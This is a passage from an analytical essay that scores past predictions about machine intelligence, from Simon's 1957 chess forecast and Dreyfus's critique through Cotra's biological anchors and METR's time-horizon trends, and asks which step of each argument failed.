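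The case for using symbols is stronger when data are scarce. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system in which a network recognises objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told *Nature* that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid still reaches 92%. The questions have a regular logical structure that suits her program, so the reduction in data may be smaller on other tasks. Sutton told the same reporter that adding a handcrafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake", but an early advantage like this one is consistent with his lesson.

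Symbolic tools often help, so Marcus can fairly say that Hinton was wrong to dismiss hybrids. The evidence doesn't support his stronger claim that these tools must be part of the solution, although Marcus (2026) calls their adoption "absolute vindication" of it. Marcus himself wrote in 2025 that attaching a code interpreter to a language model may not be the right way to combine neural and symbolic approaches.

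### Knowledge, mechanisms and theory

Training language models clearly uses human knowledge, so it is wrong to call large-scale training brute force if that means it used none. AlphaGo Zero comes much closer to using none, but its designers still gave it the rules of Go.

They may instead mean that nobody built a human-like mechanism into the system. This is largely true of a language model by itself, since attention is far more general than the mechanisms most theorists had in mind. It is false of AlphaGeometry, whose engineers built in step-by-step deduction. It is partly true of a model that writes and runs code, because engineers supply the interpreter and the model writes the rules.

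They may also mean that the method needed little theory of the mind, and this claim has the best support. Engineers didn't have to know how people understand a sentence or judge whether a box fits inside a pen. They took ideas from brains and animal learning, but kept the ones that worked, whether or not people do the same. Sutton similarly treats animals as "a source of inspiration but not constraint".

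The training text, however, comes from people who have whatever mechanisms human thought requires. They had already divided the world into objects, named causes and written out their reasoning in steps. A network that had to learn all this from raw experience might need more built in, but nobody has yet trained one capable enough to show whether it would.

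## How predictions drawn from theories of the mind have fared

Several people in this dispute predicted what machines would or would not do. A prediction is a harder test of a theory than an explanation after the event, because the forecaster can't adjust it to fit the result. But a theory of the mind doesn't by itself predict what machines will do. Deriving a prediction from one usually takes three steps, though few forecasters have set them out.

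1. People do task Y by means of mechanism X.
2. A machine also needs X to do Y.
3. Engineers will, or won't, get X into a machine by a certain date.

Only step 1 is a psychological claim, and a forecast can succeed or fail whether or not that claim is true.

### A chess champion by 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, which a journal published early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think, learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of it. Simon predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", as long as it was allowed to compete. He expected that in the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or statements about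 them.

The forecast rested on a theory of how people solve problems when they know of no workable method of calculation. Simon and Newell thought that people use heuristics, rules of thumb for cutting down a search, and they had begun to write such rules into programs. "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans," Simon said, though he admitted that there were still very few successful examples.

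Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the lecture. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports Simon's remark that he had been off by a factor of four. But he didn't think the theory had failed. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited the victory to chess knowledge as well as speed. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and its speed had only doubled since then. They estimated that each further half-move multiplied the amount of searching by four or five. If the factor is 4.5, doubling the speed adds ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5, or 0.46 of a half-move, which is too little to explain how much better it played.

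That is a good argument about one year's improvement, but it doesn't make Deep Blue the kind of heuristic player Simon had in mind in 1957. He and Munakata thought that a grandmaster almost never examines more than 1,000 branches before a move. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes.

Step 1 was incomplete in 1957. Research that Simon published with William Chase in 1973 found that masters rely heavily on recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, which is different from searching with good rules of thumb. Step 3 failed more clearly. Programmers couldn't work out and write down how masters choose which moves to consider, and in the 1970s those with the strongest programs stopped trying. The theory gave no basis for estimating how long this would take, so the ten years was a guess. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess programmer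 who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed because he "knew too much about chess".

Simon's other three predictions, about a theorem, music and psychology, get less attention. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, suggested that the nearest match for the theorem was a program's 1996 proof that settled the Robbins problem, although people had posed that problem and worked on it for about 60 years. On that reading, the theorem prediction was fulfilled about as late as the one on chess. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to score, because Simon didn't say which critics would have to approve of the music or how to count psychological theories.

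### What Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus quoted Simon's predictions and compared them with the results so far. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion. He was right that no computer would be champion by 1967.

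He also made claims of his own about which activities digital computers could take over.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1965 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation with a dictionary | Programmable | Held |
| Simple formal | Checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Held |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent | Failed in 1997 for chess and 2016 for Go |
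| Non-formal | Translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Failed |

Dreyfus's evidence came partly from Newell and Simon's records of people thinking aloud. One chess player began by noticing that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and argued that it was a different process from working through moves, which he called "counting out". In his view, cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook while staying at the edge of his awareness, so the player found it without checking every piece in turn.

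Dreyfus also argued that the concepts a chess program needs are hard to define. To choose a move, the program needs to know which pieces are in danger. But whether a piece is in danger depends on other things, such as whether capturing it would allow a forced checkmate, and defining those things properly may require knowing which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a programmer must either settle for crude definitions or define the terms in a circle. People avoid this problem, he argued, by making "danger" only as precise as the position requires.

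Chess programmers settled for a crude measure of danger. This mattered little, because a program that searches far enough ahead can often determine whether a piece will be lost. Dreyfus described how people play more accurately than Simon had in 1957, but he assumed that theirs was the only way to play well.

Dreyfus made a different kind of mistake about language. In Marr's terms, he mistook a limit on one kind of procedure for a limit on the hardware. He wrote that progress with non-formal activities must await "computers of an entirely different sort", meaning machines that were not digital. He cited Claude Shannon, who had wondered whether such problems needed a computer whose separate parts don't perform simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of neural networks, which run on digital computers.

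Other parts of Dreyfus's paper look better now than they did then. Dreyfus predicted that a chess player who could leave calculating moves to a machine would be a formidable opponent. Seirawan and colleagues report that Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue, suggested matches between players with laptops. Dreyfus also noticed that programs without heuristics had equalled or beaten programs with them in every available comparison. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems, while Hao Wang's program, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in under five minutes. This observation resembles Sutton's bitter lesson, which came 54 years later, though Dreyfus didn't expect it to apply to chess.

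In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. Seymour Papert, the AI researcher who arranged the game, wrote a reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, whose contents page lists sections called "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess. His remark about amateur chess described the programs of 1965, so the defeat doesn't refute it. But his verdict on chess and Go was about digital computers in general, and it turned out to be wrong.

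### Hofstadter's bored chess player

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would do more than play chess. He thought it would have general intelligence, and that such programs "will be just as temperamental as people". Such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change.

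Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, traces the guess to Hofstadter's view that intelligence depends on being able to step outside a task and reason about it from a higher level. Davis was writing after the 1996 match, in which Kasparov found Deep Blue's weaknesses and won. He thought events had disproved the forecast about chess programs, since a program that knew nothing but chess could already beat almost anyone. But he also thought the way Kasparov had won proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about stepping outside the game.

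Deep Blue won a year later. Davis had allowed for that, and said a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. This may well be true, but it is a different claim, and no chess result could refute it. The best chess programs still only play chess. Hofstadter's step 2 failed because a machine could pass the test by searching.

Hofstadter responded to the victory by saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He argued that we learn nothing from it about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a fair point about explanation, but his 1979 guess was about what a machine would need to win.

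#### What changed his mind

By June 2023, Hofstadter no longer thought the results could be dismissed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a transcript posted on LessWrong, records that he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind. He then saw Deep Blue, the Go programs, good translation, and systems that could answer hard questions and write poetry. He said that watching his core beliefs collapse was traumatic.

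He was especially surprised that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, because he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. Commenters on the transcript pointed out that a model adds each token it produces to its input and runs again, so what it has written can affect what it computes next. One commenter compared this to writing down your thoughts and rereading them. Because language models have at least this one loop, their success doesn't refute the idea that deep thinking needs loops.

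Hofstadter also said that the human mind now seemed less complex to him than it had when he wrote his books. This doesn't follow from what the machines can do. Like his chess forecast, it assumes that a machine and a person who succeed at the same task must do it in much the same way, though this time he reasoned from machines to people.

### Pinker's doubts

In 2002, Pinker listed five things that "generic" neural networks handle badly. He was describing the networks of the time and saying what a theory of human thought would have to add to them. People now often present the list as a failed forecast, but he gave no date and named no task that networks would still be unable to do.

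His claim implies that any machine capable of combinatorial thought will turn out not to be generic. Li and Webb's plain network learned to use roles without attention, which is evidence against the strongest reading of this, but they trained it on only a few simple patterns.

Pinker's remarks were too vague to count as either a correct or a failed forecast, because he didn't say which architectures counted as generic, which test would show combinatorial thought, or how much training was allowed. People who quote them as a failed prediction are judging the general tone of his chapter, which was pessimistic about networks.

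### LeCun's table

LeCun gave a more specific example in January 2022, in his second interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed this was too obvious for any text to explain, so he predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it was.

About a year later, GPT-4 could answer questions like this easily. It isn't a perfect test of LeCun's claim, because OpenAI had built it to accept images as well as text. But LeCun's argument was also flawed, because he assumed that if nobody explains a rule, the text doesn't contain it. Writers may never state the rule about tables, yet they describe waiters carrying trays of glasses, passengers whose coffee travels with the train, and removal men who empty a chest of drawers before lifting it. A network that has to predict the next word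 in such passages can learn the rule from its consequences.

His wider claim is still open. In May 2025 he said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he says that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, except in coding and mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that claim about prediction, at least for simple games, because Astra planned its moves using what it had learned about their effects.

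The part of LeCun's prediction about text alone may never get a clean test, because developers now also train their leading models on images and on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks. If one of these models reached human level, it would not refute that part of the prediction, since it would have learned from more than text.

### Marcus's wall

*Nautilus* published Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Marcus wrote that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, a more cautious claim than the title, which suggests that progress was about to stop. He based it on a theory he had developed since the 1990s, that networks learn the patterns in their training data but generalise badly to cases outside it.

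Marcus's forecast of a wall was wrong if it meant that progress would end. GPT-4 came out a year later, and deep learning has greatly improved the best models since. But in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus says his main point was that such systems would "never be reliable enough", and that more data would not fix their trouble with facts, reasoning and unusual cases. At the end of 2025, he considered this vindicated.

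Whether large-scale training has been enough depends on how reliable a system needs to be. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 20% of tasks to 2%. An optimist can fairly call that rapid progress, since the system makes a tenth as many mistakes. But its chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a mistake is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so someone who needs all 100 to be right still can't rely on it. Marcus was right that errors would persist, but he didn't say how low the error rate would have to fall to prove him wrong.

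His forecast that GPT-5 would be "underwhelming" has the same weakness, because the word describes a reaction, which depends on what people had expected. R&D World notes that the model met a considerable backlash when it came out. Yet it scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index of capabilities.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also made a forecast that others can score. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on ten tasks, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel that both men accept.

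| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best people in the world | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

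The threshold is strict because Brundage needs two tasks from the last row even if AI can do all six in the first two. Success on the tasks in the last row depends on opinions about quality, except for the proof task, which requires a system to convert 20 papers out of 20. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper would pass only 36% of the time.

The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. As an ordinary money bet, this would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The money is mostly symbolic, since both men have promised to make their donations whoever wins.

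The bet is still open. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are the most relevant evidence from earlier sections, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Marcus also forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts posted on LessWrong.

Neither result would be much of a test of Marcus's theory of the mind, because the bet is about how soon machines will have certain abilities. If Brundage wins with a system that writes and runs code, Marcus can say that it succeeded because it was a hybrid. A win for Marcus because the judges didn't like the screenplays wouldn't show that screenwriting requires symbols. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

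### Sceptical forecasts that have held up so far

Some of the sceptics' most successful predictions have been about physical tasks. Brooks thought that perception and movement were the hard part of intelligence, and in January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. He expected that robots with dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030. LeCun made a similar point in a later interview, saying that language models can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, as a ten-year-old can (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*).

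Progress with household robots has been slow, as forecast, but this isn't strong evidence for the theory behind the forecast, because many theories predict it. Movement may have taken most of evolution's time to develop, as Brooks argued, or machines may lack a good model of the world, as LeCun thinks. Robots may also have had too little training data, since the internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of what hands feel when they pick up a plate. Expensive, fragile hardware would slow progress in any case.

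The expectation that networks would need far more data than people has also held for grammar, though less well for Atari games.

### Forecasts from the other side

Believers in learning and scale have also made predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Marcus opened his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" with this forecast.

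Hinton's reason was that a network can learn from far more scans than any doctor sees. That is true, and networks have matched radiologists at some tasks. But a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with the medical history, and talks to other doctors. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice about training made sense only if the timing was right and reading images was most of the job.

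Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes an offer to bet against that guess. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a similar statement by Musk as mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because current systems have uneven abilities. It also rates as false a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025.

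Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began. In 1960 the computer scientist Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this the first prediction short-range enough to have already failed completely. He also pointed out that Bar-Hillel, who collected other people's failed forecasts, had in 1959 repeated an estimate that a reliable and versatile machine for reading print was about five years away.

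### Where the arguments went wrong

| Forecast | Theory behind it | Result so far | Step that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years | People solve problems by heuristic search | Happened after 40 years | Failed: the theory was incomplete and gave no basis for the date |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can do little in chess and nothing in ordinary language | People see what is relevant without following rules | Wrong | Failed: he took the human way to be the only way |
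| Hofstadter, 1979: a program that beats anyone at chess will have general intelligence | Intelligence requires stepping outside the task | Wrong | Failed: a program could pass the test by searching |
| Pinker, 2002: generic networks can't have combinatorial thoughts | Thought has parts and structure | Can't be scored | Unclear: he didn't define "generic" |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Networks can learn from more examples than people | Wrong | Failed: he took one task for the whole job |
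| Brooks, 2018: no generally available dexterous hands before 2030 | Perception and movement are the hard part | Open | Holding, though other theories predict it too |
| LeCun, 2022: text won't teach a model that an object moves with its table | Physical knowledge comes from observation | Example wrong, wider claim open | Failed: text contains more than writers explain |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Networks generalise badly outside their training data | Progress continued and errors persisted | Unclear: he gave no measure of the wall |
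| Marcus and Brundage, 2024: eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | None that the bet can test | Open | Will test timing, not mechanism |

Few of these failures came from a plainly false theory of people. Simon's 1957 account of chess masters comes closest, but it was incomplete rather than wrong. The sceptics made most of their mistakes at step 2. Dreyfus described human experts fairly well, but he treated that description as a requirement for any expert. Hofstadter made a related mistake, and he also chose a test that a program could pass without the ability he cared about. A program could also do well on Levesque's Winograd schemas without the common sense they were meant to measure.

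These two errors call for different corrections. If a forecaster has mistaken one route to an ability for the only one, the machine has the ability, and the claim that the route is necessary is false. That claim may still be true if the machine only passed a poor test of the ability. Deep Blue's victory shows that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence, but not whether writing a good novel requires it.

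Pinker, Marcus and Musk made claims too vague to be either refuted or counted as successes. Both camps also got timing wrong. Simon expected machines to succeed at chess sooner than they did, and Hofstadter, who expected machines to take centuries, seems to have greatly overestimated the time needed.

### Why famous failures mislead

The table can't show how often forecasts drawn from theories of the mind fail, because it includes only cases people still talk about, and those are mostly forecasts that failed in an amusing way. Suppose cognitive scientists made 50 forecasts and 30 were right. If people remember half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, they will remember 10 failures and one or two successes. The scientists will seem to have been wrong about 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

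Each side also picks examples that suit it. Supporters of scaling quote LeCun's table, and Marcus quotes Hinton on radiologists. Forecasters such as David Levy, a Scottish chess master, get left out. In 1968 Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) compared two decades of forecasts about chess, including the ones that were nearly right.

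In 1997, Simon and Munakata predicted that pattern recognition would gradually replace brute-force search as the main tool for building strong systems. They also wrote that human programmers couldn't supply the patterns, so machines would have to learn them. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and examined a thousandth as many positions as its rival, closely matches their description. Almost nobody quotes this forecast, and Simon is remembered instead for one that was 30 years off.

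Whether a prediction looks right also depends on when it is judged. On chess, Dreyfus looked right and Simon looked foolish in 1967, but by 1997 it was closer to the reverse. Large-scale training recently overturned Dreyfus's verdict on language, Hofstadter's estimate of hundreds of years and LeCun's example of the table. Because these failures share a cause, they are closer to one surprise than to three independent tests of cognitive science.

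A fairer record would start with every forecast a group of people made at a certain time, chosen before anyone knew the results. Each forecast would need a date, a test and a probability. It would also help if forecasters recorded which of the three steps they relied on, so that a wrong forecast about machines didn't automatically count against a theory about people.

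## How forecasts use brain comparisons and measured trends

Some forecasters try to avoid deciding which mechanisms intelligence requires. They compare the computing power of machines with that of the brain, or they measure how quickly machines are improving and extend the trend. Both methods still depend on assumptions about how people learn or work.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was programming a computer to compare two images of a scene and found the machine far too slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought computers were already fast enough and the field lacked theory. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it needed about a million times more computing power.

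Moravec's best-known estimate, which he explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from the retina because scientists understand it better than most of the brain.

1. The retina processes about ten images a second and detects edges and motion at a million points in each.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
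3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, a $10,000 chip could do up to 10¹⁴ operations a second, ten times his target, but that speed alone didn't make it as intelligent as a person.

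Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar calculation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Simulating every connection between neurons would take about 10¹⁹ a second. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that people disagreed more about whether the software would exist than about the hardware.

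The most careful estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain comes from Carlsmith (2020), who consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second in total. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second.

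Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer. Similarly, the brain can show that an amount of computation is sufficient for intelligence, but not that it is necessary. Even with enough computation, people would still need to know how to build an intelligent system.

### A lifetime of computation

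A brain's speed also gives an estimate of how much computation it does while a person grows up and learns. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations in that time.

Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the 6*ND* formula, a little over half as many. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and xAI haven't published exact figures for their leading models, but Epoch has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The table shows these totals in human lifetimes of computation, at different assumed brain speeds.

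| Brain's operations a second | Operations in 32 years | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

If 10¹⁵ is about right, training these models took far more computation than a brain does while a person grows up. Yet the models need many more words than people do to learn grammar, and their weights usually stay fixed after release. So a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough to produce human-like learning with the training methods companies have used.

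The comparison doesn't show what else is needed. It could be anything that might explain how children learn grammar from so few words, such as inborn structure or richer experience. Or the brain may do far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, in which case the models haven't matched it yet.

### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used such calculations to forecast when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She weighted six estimates of the computation required, which she called biological anchors. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

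| Anchor | What it compares training to | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
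| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times the simple product, 10²⁴, partly because man-made machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has helped. Feedback is almost immediate for a model learning to finish sentences, but it might take months for a model learning to run a company.

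How much weight a forecaster gives each anchor depends partly on their theory of cognition. Someone who thinks engineers can find a learning method about as good as a child's should favour the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor makes more sense for someone who thinks children depend on a lot of inborn structure that engineers would have to search for as blindly as evolution did. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, so the old argument about what is inborn matters as much to these forecasts as it did to Chomsky.

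Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050, and she rounded the median to 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

#### Why the date looks late

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the main mistake was underestimating the growth of effective computation, and had nothing to do with the brain. Effective computation counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently algorithms use it. The article cites John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with Epoch's later measurements. Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the measured rate gives a 140,000-fold increase.

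She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

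A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, until 2041, but 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, until 2031. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the result was 2030.

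That is a good explanation of why her date now looks late, but it doesn't confirm the anchors. Nobody has built a transformative model yet, so nobody knows how much computation that takes.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The post is a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

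In his view, the amount of computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds. The requirement keeps falling as that knowledge grows, but nobody can say how fast, and biology doesn't help predict the rate.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the anchors are most useful as a soft upper limit, because once a project can afford to train a transformative model by a very wasteful method, someone will probably use that method or a cheaper one. He also said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions.

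The reply answers the comparison with watts, because researchers have measured how a model's loss falls as training computation grows. But Yudkowsky had also objected that an upper limit means nothing if the wasteful method wouldn't work at all. He suspected that a much larger GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Later models have gone well past GPT-4, which counts against that guess, but it isn't a clean test because companies also added reinforcement learning and other new methods.

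Yudkowsky is right that a date can't be derived from a brain comparison alone. Karnofsky's limit is informative only for people who already believe that training at that scale would produce the missing abilities. Someone who thinks a network must have built-in variables or a built-in world model has no reason to accept the limit.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress without mentioning brains. It records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of the form

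*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is one hour and β is 0.6. The model then completes 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. To be 80% reliable, it has to stick to tasks of about 12 minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
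|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are a little over four months.

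Forecasters extrapolate by assuming that the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. A 12-hour horizon would then reach a working month of 167 hours after 3.8 doublings, and a working year of 2,000 hours after 7.4.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

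The dates depend much more on the choice of trend than on the starting point. If the 12-hour figure were 20% too high, the dates in the middle row would move by only about six weeks.

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best model in October 2026 should have a horizon of about 48 hours, three times that limit. The test can therefore no longer show whether the trend is continuing. Even a reliable result would mean that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and these tasks are easier to score than most office work.

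### What a longer task requires

Extending the line also relies on a theory that a month's work needs more of the same abilities as a day's work, or new ones that models will gain soon enough to keep the trend going. People who expect a missing mechanism to stop the trend reject this assumption. A new employee spends much of the first month learning how the company works, and gets better at the job as a result. This ability to keep learning from experience is called continual learning. If a model can't do it without changing its weights, its progress should slow once tasks are long enough for such learning to matter.

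Others expect the missing ability to be a world model. A worker on a long project has to divide a vague goal into steps and predict the result of each. Transformer reports that advocates of world models think language models are unreliable at this because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect. But Transformer also found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Some people think AI may not need very long time horizons. Astral Codex Ten points out that people can split most long projects into tasks that take less than a year. An AI company can finish longer projects even if its average employee leaves within a year. This is a good reply to the idea that a machine must work alone for years, but it is less convincing about continual learning, because employees learn while they are at the company and teach their replacements.

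### The 2026 forecasts compared

The best-known forecasts differ partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can begin serious self-improvement, which may take a horizon of a few weeks to a few months | about April 2027 to January 2028, if METR's trend continues |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
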